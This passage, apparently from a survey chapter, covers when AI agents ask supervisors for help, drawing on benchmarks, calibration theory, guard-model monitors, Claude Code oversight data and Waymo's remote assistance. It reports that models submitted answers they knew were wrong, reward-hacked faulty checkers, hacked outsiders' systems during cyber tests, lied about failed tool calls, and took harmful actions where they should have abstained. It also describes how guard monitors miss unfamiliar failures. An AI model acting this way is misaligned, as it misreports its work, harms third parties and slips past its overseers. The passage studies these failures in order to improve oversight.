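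Training a language model can therefore cause goal misgeneralization, at least in small models and with data arranged to produce it. The CoinRun agent's features seem to have left out the coin, but these models' written reasoning contained evidence of their error. An agent could compare its reasoning with its chosen option and ask its supervisor whenever the two disagreed. This check would miss every case in which the model skipped the reasoning or adjusted it to fit the answer.

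### Planted gaps in HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests agents' skill at asking. It uses 300 tasks from existing benchmarks. Half are changes to real software, and half are database questions that the agent answers by writing an SQL query. Human annotators planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks, usually three to five in each. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that different users define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

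HiL-Bench includes a task only if reference models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given all the missing facts. Agents could use a tool to question a simulated human. Another language model judged each question by comparing it with the list of planted gaps. If the question targeted one of them, the tool returned the stored answer, and otherwise it returned "irrelevant question". In a validation test, the judging model rejected about 9% of the questions that human annotators considered relevant. The stored answers are always correct, so HiL-Bench isolates the agent's part in the exchange from the supervisor's.

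Two quantities describe how well an agent asks. Precision is the share of its questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The benchmark combines them in a score called Ask-F1, which is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Recall is 4/5, or 0.8, and precision is 4/50, or 0.08. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 0.145. An ordinary average would be 0.44, so the harmonic mean makes it much harder to get a good score by asking the supervisor a large number of questions.

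The next table gives results for four of the strongest models of early 2026. A model passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
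| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

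Each of the four models passed at least two thirds of the software tasks with full information, but none passed more than 9.4% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.5, which the researchers list separately, passed 32%. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models guess more on software tasks because they have seen so much ordinary programming practice that they treat a common default as an answer.

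The pass rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. SQL tasks contain four gaps on average. If Claude Opus 4.6 resolved each gap independently with probability 0.612, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts (0.612⁴), and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. Its actual pass rate with three attempts was 39.3%, so an agent that resolves about 60% of the gaps can still fail about 60% of the tasks. The same arithmetic applies to any job outside the benchmark that depends on several facts only the user has.

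GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per SQL task, too few to resolve four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task and found far more of the gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions did not address a gap.

Most of the gaps became visible only once the agent had started working. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the tool for asking questions, but no access to the database or its documentation. Recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps, as would a supervisor who reviews only the initial plan.

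### Failures to notice and failures to act

The researchers also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. In the GPT models, most reasoning failures came from a wrong belief that the model applied consistently. When asked for badges related to mentorship, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, the model built its query on a database column that the documentation stated did not exist. Having someone to ask hardly changed this pattern, because the model had not detected that anything was missing.

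Claude Opus 4.6 failed differently. In some runs it wrote that the task was impossible as stated but submitted an answer anyway. The sample is small. It contains 20 SQL failures in which the model had a tool for asking but pursued the wrong objective or made something up, and in 8 of them it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Still, these runs show that an agent can notice a problem and then fail to ask about it, which a single pass rate does not reveal. Being better at detecting problems would not have helped in these cases.

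An agent can also notice that it lacks information without noticing that the information matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) found that agents uncovered facts that change the best plan only slightly more often than facts that leave it unchanged.

### Instructions, training and newer models

Agents ask too seldom partly because of the software around the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial programming tools. With default settings, the agents seldom used their built-in way of asking, in part because some of the tools discourage questions once coding has begun. The researchers then added a separate tool for asking and detailed instructions about when to use it. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from passing 7% of tasks to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Code, running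 Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15%.

Codex improved most when told that it must ask and would fail otherwise, while Claude Code gained more from a rule against inferring an answer from patterns in the existing code. Instructions that work in one tool may therefore help little in another, and Trinh, Luu and colleagues found that some made a second tool worse.

Instructions also helped when the agent had an incentive to cheat. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested eight models on problems with a faulty automatic checker that sometimes rejected correct solutions. Models could reward hack, meaning satisfy the checker without doing the task properly. A written policy combined with a channel for reporting the fault reduced reward hacking by 78%, while the share of problems solved stayed about the same (52.5%, against 50.6% with neither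 measure). A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro reported most often, in 53.3% of its runs, and solved as many problems as before, so it was not reporting as a way of giving up.

Training can improve a model's ability to judge when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on 120 HiL-Bench tasks of one type and tested it on 30 others. The model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The precision and recall of its questions improved on the held-out tasks, as did its pass rate. A model trained only on SQL tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve by itself.

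The reward may have taught the model a habit of asking rather than judgement about when to ask. If a question has probability p of being relevant, its immediate expected reward is 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive whenever p exceeds 25%. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds another 0.25 at the end, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. The reward therefore favours asking even when a question is probably irrelevant. Every task in HiL-Bench also contains gaps, so the model never meets a complete request that calls for no questions. If the model had learned only that tasks of this form always lack a few facts, the transfer between SQL and software would look much the same. Gopher's needless questions came from a habit of this kind. A set of tasks with no gaps would distinguish the two explanations.

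Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first in early December 2026 with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT 6 Astra scored 65.32. The scores appear to be the percentage of all 300 tasks that a model passes in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33 there, so the best score has roughly doubled since the spring. Opus 4.6 scored only 24 in the original paper, which suggests that the test conditions also changed, so it is safer to compare scores within the leaderboard than with those in the paper.

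Newer models are evidently not always better at asking. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 32.33, below the 39.67 of GPT 5.5, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 50.33, below the 62.00 of Gemini 4 Argon. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining shortfall is due to poor asking, because the older models failed between 9% and 33% of the tasks even with full information. Of the 300 tasks, 200 are public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar tasks.

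### Calibration

An agent could also decide when to ask by estimating how likely it is to be right. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it is 80% confident in are correct.

Researchers had reported both that language models are well calibrated and that they are overconfident. To resolve this conflict, Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions in 2025, using the probability a model gave to its chosen letter as its confidence. They found that the two reports concerned different kinds of model. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated, and earlier work had found that their calibration improves as they become more capable. Models with further training for chat are poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones are no better calibrated than the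 rest.

However, Plaut writes that chat training "distorts — but does not erase" the information about uncertainty in a model's confidence. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Plaut gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The model is badly calibrated, but a rule that it asks whenever its confidence is below 0.85 would catch every error.

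How much calibration matters thus depends on the rule for asking. A percentile threshold, like those in the CoinRun tests, uses only the order of the scores. But a rule that weighs the chance of an error against the burden of a question needs the actual probability, so using a chat model's raw confidence would make the agent ask at the wrong times.

Most of what agents do is unlike answering multiple-choice questions. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tests agents on longer tasks, such as handling requests from airline customers, and finds almost the opposite pattern. The calibration of recent leading models has improved noticeably, but they have not become consistently better across benchmarks at telling which tasks they will solve and which they will fail. An agent may correctly expect to fail 30% of its tasks without being able to say which, in which case it would do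 little better than chance at choosing which tasks to ask about.

A model can also be well calibrated in some situations and badly calibrated in others. In the biased questions that Mishra and colleagues used for training, option A was always correct, so a model that gave A a probability of 1 would have been perfectly calibrated. With the options shuffled, the same model would be just as confident but right only about a quarter of the time.

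### A Bayesian rule for handing over

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out a rule for what an agent should do with such a probability. In his model, a cheap "junior" language model works on a problem step by step and can hand it over at any point to a more capable "senior" one. The rule would also apply to a human supervisor if it counted the person's time and the delay against handing over.

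The junior model starts with a belief b, the probability that its finished answer will be correct, and updates it after each step using Bayes' rule. Suppose b is 0.7, so the odds of success are 7 to 3, and the next step produces a signal, such as high entropy, that is three times as common in failing runs as in successful ones. The odds drop to 7 to 9, and b becomes 0.44. Shaikh stresses that entropy is only evidence. The system has to learn from earlier runs with known outcomes how strongly each signal points to failure.

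Four quantities then determine when to hand over: the cost L of a wrong answer, the cost γ of handing over, the probability q that the senior model is right, and the cost κ of each further step by the junior. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average. Finishing alone, with n steps left, costs nκ + (1 − b)L. Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − γ/L + nκ/L.

With invented values of L = 100, γ = 10, q = 0.95, κ = 0.1 and n = 50, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.90, so the agent should hand over if it is less than 90% sure of success. If L, the loss from a wrong answer, is only 20, the threshold falls to 0.70. A high threshold therefore doesn't mean the agent is too cautious when errors do serious harm.

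This comparison leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding. Another step may reveal whether the run is going well, and the agent can still hand over afterwards. Shaikh proves that the best rule is still a threshold on b, but the threshold changes from step to step. It is never higher than the simple threshold, because waiting has some value.

All of this relies on b being right. In the final step of the same example, where n = 0 and the threshold is 0.85, the agent keeps problems on which it puts its chance of success at 95%. If it actually succeeds on only 60% of them, its average loss is 40 per problem, compared with 15 for handing one over. Shaikh proves that the calibration error limits the rule's extra loss relative to the ideal rule, and he concludes that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated rule. Confident errors matter most because the agent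 never hands those problems over.

Shaikh tested the rule on programming problems with a junior model of 1.5 billion parameters and a senior one of 7 billion. Handing a problem to the senior model partway through worked better than judging the finished answer with the same resources, and the belief became more informative as the junior model wrote. The experiment used one fixed threshold, so it did not test the changing threshold from the theory. *LEASH* (2026) tested a related method on agents that operate a computer. An agent that handed tasks to a stronger model when it was uncertain completed more tasks than an agent that handed over the same share at random. Shuffling when the handovers happened made the results worse. In CoinRun, by contrast, asking at random was very hard to beat.

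The rule assumes that q is the same for every problem, but problems that the junior model fails to solve may also be hard for the senior one. The source of the labelled runs is a more serious difficulty when the agent has learned the wrong goal. If the runs come from situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal agree, every run in which the agent competently pursues the proxy counts as a success. The agent would then learn that its ordinary signs of competence predict a correct result, and it would be most confident when it pursues the wrong goal well.

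### Out-of-distribution detectors for guard models

Many deployed language models come with a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the conversation and flags unsafe behaviour. A flag can block the response or send the conversation to a person, so the guard acts as an external rule on the agent. Like the agent, the guard can fail in unfamiliar situations.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured whether out-of-distribution detectors can compensate when an agent fails to ask. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that researchers can hardly find a new one to test them on, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on data that left out seven known kinds. These included extreme flattery of the user, scheming, jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of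 its safety rules) and lies about tool use. For example, every call to an outside tool in the training conversations succeeded and was labelled "safe". In a test conversation, the call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked. The guard model had been trained only on safe tool calls and missed the lie.

The two most useful kinds of detector measure perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal features are from their training average, relative to how much they usually vary in each direction. The combined system raises a flag if the guard or any detector does.

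Adding both detectors raised the share of unfamiliar failures caught from 39% to 45%, at a low rate of false alarms on familiar, safe conversations. This gain was larger than that from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the combination still missed 55% of unfamiliar failures. False alarms will be more common on unusual but harmless conversations, and the benchmark includes ordinary exchanges in Swahili to measure them. Developers can add harmless cases like these to the training data afterwards.

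This result is more encouraging than the Deep SVDD result in CoinRun, perhaps because a failed tool call changes a conversation's text more than a moved coin changes an image. But it does not show that detectors would recognize a wrong goal in a conversation that otherwise looks familiar.

### Questions and interruptions in actual use

Anthropic's study of Claude Code, published in February 2026, covers millions of interactions. The Decoder reports that the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35% of these pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Together, 59% of the pauses concerned what the user wanted or would allow. Most of the others were for test results, diagnostic information, or passwords and other access.

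New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of work steps, and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of these cases, the agent should have asked first. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, such cases make up at most about 3% of their work steps. The true number of missed questions could be far higher, because users interrupt only when they notice a problem, and they watched less closely over time. Experienced users let the agent run without approving its steps in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

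In wider use of Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks. On complex tasks, users therefore rely more on the agent to judge when to stop, even though that judgment is harder.

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests broke into real systems belonging to outsiders instead of stopping. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

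If the models had a way to reach the testers during the run, asking whether the systems were real could have exposed the error. The need to ask was unusually hard to see because the false information came from the supervisors themselves. The models faced a contradiction between their instructions and their observations, much like the contradictory requests in HiL-Bench. An agent that chooses wrongly in HiL-Bench fails a test, but in this case the error harmed outsiders who had no part in the test.

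## The cost of asking and what to do while waiting

Asking the testers would have been a minor inconvenience compared with breaking into outsiders' systems. In everyday use, it is less obvious whether asking is worthwhile, because every question takes up the supervisor's time and makes the agent wait.

### When a question is worth its cost

For a single decision, Shaikh's comparison of handing over with finishing alone becomes a simple rule. Let pₐ be the probability of an error if the agent acts alone, pₛ the probability of one if it asks and follows the answer, H the harm an error does, and c the cost of a query. Asking reduces the expected harm from pₐ × H to pₛ × H, so the agent should ask when

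(pₐ − pₛ) × H > c.

Suppose the agent errs 2% of the time, the supervisor errs 0.5% of the time, and the cost of asking is equivalent to 5 units of harm. Asking lowers the chance of an error by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when an error would do more than about 333 units of harm (5 / 0.015). If an error would do 10,000 units of harm, asking prevents an expected 150, and the agent should ask. If an error would do only 100, asking prevents an expected 1.5, and the agent should act alone.

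Harm and query cost have to be measured in the same unit. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) uses human time for both. Before each attempt at a task, the robot either asks a person to steer it, which takes that person's time, or tries alone and risks a failure that someone has to deal with. It estimates its chance of success from recent attempts in similar states. The researchers assumed that the person always succeeds, so pₛ is zero. In two simulated tasks and one with a real robot, the method used less total human time than the alternatives they tested.

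The robot's estimate of its chance of failure is deliberately optimistic because it subtracts a margin for uncertainty. This makes the robot more willing to try alone where it has little experience, which is sensible when a failure wastes only a few minutes and teaches the robot something. If errors were irreversible, the same margin would still make the robot more willing to act alone where it has the least experience.

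The rule also assumes that the agent knows its own error rate, but an agent with a wrong goal misjudges it. Such an agent might estimate its error rate at 0.4%, based on training, but actually err 60% of the time in the new situation. Since its estimate is below the supervisor's error rate of 0.5%, the agent won't ask, however large the harm is. Yet if an error would cause a harm of 10,000, asking would prevent an expected harm of 5,950. Designers can avoid relying on the agent's estimate by making it ask before every action above a certain level of harm, whatever its confidence. But then the agent has to recognize the harm, and the coffee robot doesn't know whether breaking the vase would be harmful.

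### Queues

The burden a query puts on supervisors also depends on how many other agents are asking. If a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent asks 20 questions a day and each answer takes 3 minutes, supervisors will spend 1,000 hours a day answering. That is 125 eight-hour shifts without breaks, or one for every eight agents.

In practice supervisors need some slack, because questions come in at irregular times. Consider one supervisor who receives questions at random and whose answers take 3 minutes on average but vary widely in length. In the standard model of such a queue, a question waits on average

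W = 3 minutes × u / (1 − u)

before the supervisor gets to it, where u is the share of time the supervisor is busy. The wait is 12 minutes when the supervisor is busy 80% of the time and 57 minutes at 95%. The difference between the two is only three questions an hour (16 against 19). A supervisor with almost no spare time takes very long to clear the backlog from a busy spell.

Supervisors should share one queue rather than each handle a fixed group of agents, because sharing shortens waits considerably. In the same model, with ten supervisors sharing a queue, a question waits about 37 seconds on average when each supervisor is busy 80% of the time, and about five minutes when each is busy 95% of the time.

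These figures assume that agents ask independently. That assumption fails when copies of one policy all meet the same distribution shift, because they have the same network and threshold, and an observation that makes one copy ask will make the others ask too. If a bank redesigns its website overnight, every agent that uses the site may have a question the next morning. Ten supervisors can answer 200 questions an hour, so if 1,000 agents ask at once, the last one waits five hours. Staffing for an average day does not prevent this delay, and a shared shift is one of the situations in which agents most need help.

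### Driverless taxis in a power cut

The driverless-taxi company Waymo runs a system of this kind on public roads. Its cars drive themselves but send a request to a remote assistant when a situation is ambiguous, and the assistants do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week, so each hour of an assistant's work covered about 34 rides. Even with no idle time, an assistant had less than two minutes per ride on average.

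In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that assistants return to a common pool after each request. It added that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. This doesn't show how busy the assistants are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars get help.

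On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

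Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the first traffic lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests for help began to rise far above normal, and the company suspended its service about 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. The total overstates the effect of the failed lights because it includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers. The filing doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, so the size of the surge is unknown.

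The confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. On this day, hundreds of cars applied it to the same unusual situation. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Replacing many separate answers with one decision is efficient when the questions are nearly identical, but a wrong decision affects every car in the region.

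### When stopping is not safe

The simplest policy for an agent waiting for an answer is to do nothing. This is safe for the coffee robot, but a car that does nothing at an intersection blocks the road. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the power cut. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. The surge in requests also made Waymo slower to answer its hotline for emergency crews. The city's transport agency (SFMTA) likewise lists three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

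Companies usually plan for a missing answer with a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop at the side of the road. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar manoeuvre for a lost connection. In the power cut, however, the answers were slow, and according to Waymo's filing, its cars wait until an assistant responds. A fallback policy therefore needs a time limit, after which the agent stops waiting and moves to a safer state. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that the plan also assumes the car can reach the side of the road without the help it asked for.

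The rule for when to ask should include the cost of waiting. If each minute of delay costs d, a query with a wait of W minutes has a total cost of c + d × W. In the earlier example, asking prevented an expected harm of 150. With d = 3, a 12-minute wait makes the total cost 41, so asking is still worthwhile. A 57-minute wait raises it to 176, which is more than the harm prevented, so acting alone is better.

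When supervisors are overloaded, the agent can give up the task instead of acting alone, and sometimes it should. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 100, so giving up loses 100. If acting alone has an expected loss of 200 and asking has one of 226, including the supervisor's possible errors, giving up is the best choice. With the shorter wait, the expected loss from asking is only 91, so asking is best. An agent with a harmless way to give up can therefore cope with a slow supervisor much better than one that must either act or wait.

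### Caution without a supervisor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyzes an agent that has nobody to ask. In each of T rounds, the agent observes a situation described by n numbers and either commits to the policy it learned in training or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives the agent no information about what committing would have earned.

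The origin represents a completely familiar situation, and a situation's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing at the origin earns a positive reward and that situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They also assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, a condition called Lipschitz continuity. This prevents a sudden drop from a good outcome to a terrible one between two similar situations.

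Some caution is provably necessary, because an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Committing might earn 1 each time or lose about L × T, and the agent can find out which only by trying. One bad attempt could cancel the gains of a whole run, but an agent that never tries could miss all of those gains.

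For less extreme cases, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that always abstains farther than about ln T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. This radius is about 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. It can be larger in a longer run because there are more rounds in which to make up for a loss. The algorithm divides the region inside the radius into small cubes. The agent commits in each cube until the rewards there show with high confidence that committing is harmful, then abstains there for the rest of the run. The radius stays fixed during a run, so experience can only reduce the area in which the agent commits.

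Under these assumptions, the average regret per round tends to zero as T grows, but it can do so very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the main term in the bound on total regret is T^((n+1)/(n+2)). For a million rounds, that is 10,000 if one number describes each situation and about 316,000 if ten do. The logarithmic factors make the second figure much larger, so the guarantee provides little assurance for agents that take whole images as input.

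The algorithm also needs to know L and to measure distances exactly. For goal misgeneralization, the most demanding requirement is that the agent must observe the true reward, perhaps with some noise, whenever it commits. The coffee robot would need someone to tell it that breaking the vase was bad. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreversible in an absolute sense, because any given loss becomes tolerable in a long enough run.

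### Telling language models to quit

An agent built on a language model can abstain by quitting its task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions to quit make such agents safer. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a framework in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. In each task, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. A separately prompted language model scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

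In one task, the user asks the agent to withdraw a Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent sent everything to the first address. When a sentence was added saying it could quit at any time, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. It stopped and asked the user which address to use when a longer prompt said it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

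Across all 12 models, the longer prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The short prompt raised safety by 0.17. The effects varied widely between models, as these results for the longer prompt show.

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
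| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because the six proprietary models lost about 0.10 while the open-weight ones gained about 0.04. Most of the models also scored only around 1 out of 3 to begin with, so they had little helpfulness to lose. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

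Plaut, who supervised the experiment, points out that it lacks a control. The longer prompt permits quitting and also tells the model to think about safety, so either could have caused the improvement. He plans to add a prompt that stresses safety without mentioning quitting.

The published figures suggest that quitting was not the only cause of the higher safety scores. Llama 3.3 70B quit 2% of its tasks. A task's safety score can rise by at most 3, so quitting could raise the model's average by at most about 0.06, but the average rose by 0.115. The rest must be due to more careful behaviour or to chance. For GPT-5, quitting could explain the whole gain only if nearly every task it quit would otherwise have received the lowest safety score. Quitting probably matters much more for Claude 4 Sonnet, which quit almost three quarters of its tasks.

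### Knowing when to abstain

ToolEmu's tasks are designed to go wrong, so quitting is usually reasonable. They don't show whether an agent would also quit tasks it could safely finish. The benchmark *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) measures both failing to stop and stopping unnecessarily, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the environment, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

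A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random without reading the task would average at most 25%. A language model does most of the scoring by judging the agent's final message. For tasks that involve changing something, a program also checks whether the agent took the critical action.

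Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs right (59.5%), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%), and the average was 45.7%. Models were correct on an average of 80.6% of tasks where they should act and 59.1% of tasks where they should abstain. If these skills were unrelated, models would get about 48% of pairs right (0.806 × 0.591). That is close to the actual average, so being good at tasks evidently did little to help a model recognize when to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Stronger models released since then may have improved here, as they did on HiL-Bench.

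Models abstained correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information. An agent that followed the cost rule would be more careful in the first group, where mistakes usually do more harm. In one set of runs, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have abstained, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

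The agents abstained in about 60% of the runs that called for it. In another 18%, they held back from the critical action but did not clearly refuse or ask for clarification. This did no immediate harm, but in real use a supervisor might never learn that the agent needed an answer. In about 20% of runs, the agents neither held back nor objected. In the remaining 2.6%, the final message described a refusal, but in most of these runs the agent had already taken the critical action.

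When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the agents' failures occurred after a tool had already returned the relevant information. In a task with contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing reservation before they pointed out the contradiction, so stopping at that point left the user without a flight. If they had checked the new booking first, they could have asked while the old reservation was still valid.

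## How reliable the supervisor's answers are

An agent that asks for help in time still needs a correct answer. Tests of asking often assume it will get one. HiL-Bench stores a correct answer for every gap, and the supervisor in CoinRun had trained on the test levels. Human supervisors make mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on what the agent asks them to do. To approve an action, a supervisor has to notice when something is wrong with it. To supply a missing fact, they have to know it and put it into words. To take over the task, they have to understand the situation and then do the task themselves.

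### Approving an action

In its manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through permission prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe.

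A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work on code with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode, which reviews actions automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

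The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Part of the drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because the testers missed about five in six even at the start.

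The study probably makes human review look worse than it is in ordinary work. The testers were not working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated option the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have caught them all. But in Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

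Independent experiments also find that people approve too much, though the rates vary widely. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied each action individually. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still had to make most decisions during the day.

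| Action beyond the request | Approved when asked about every action | Approved when their own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
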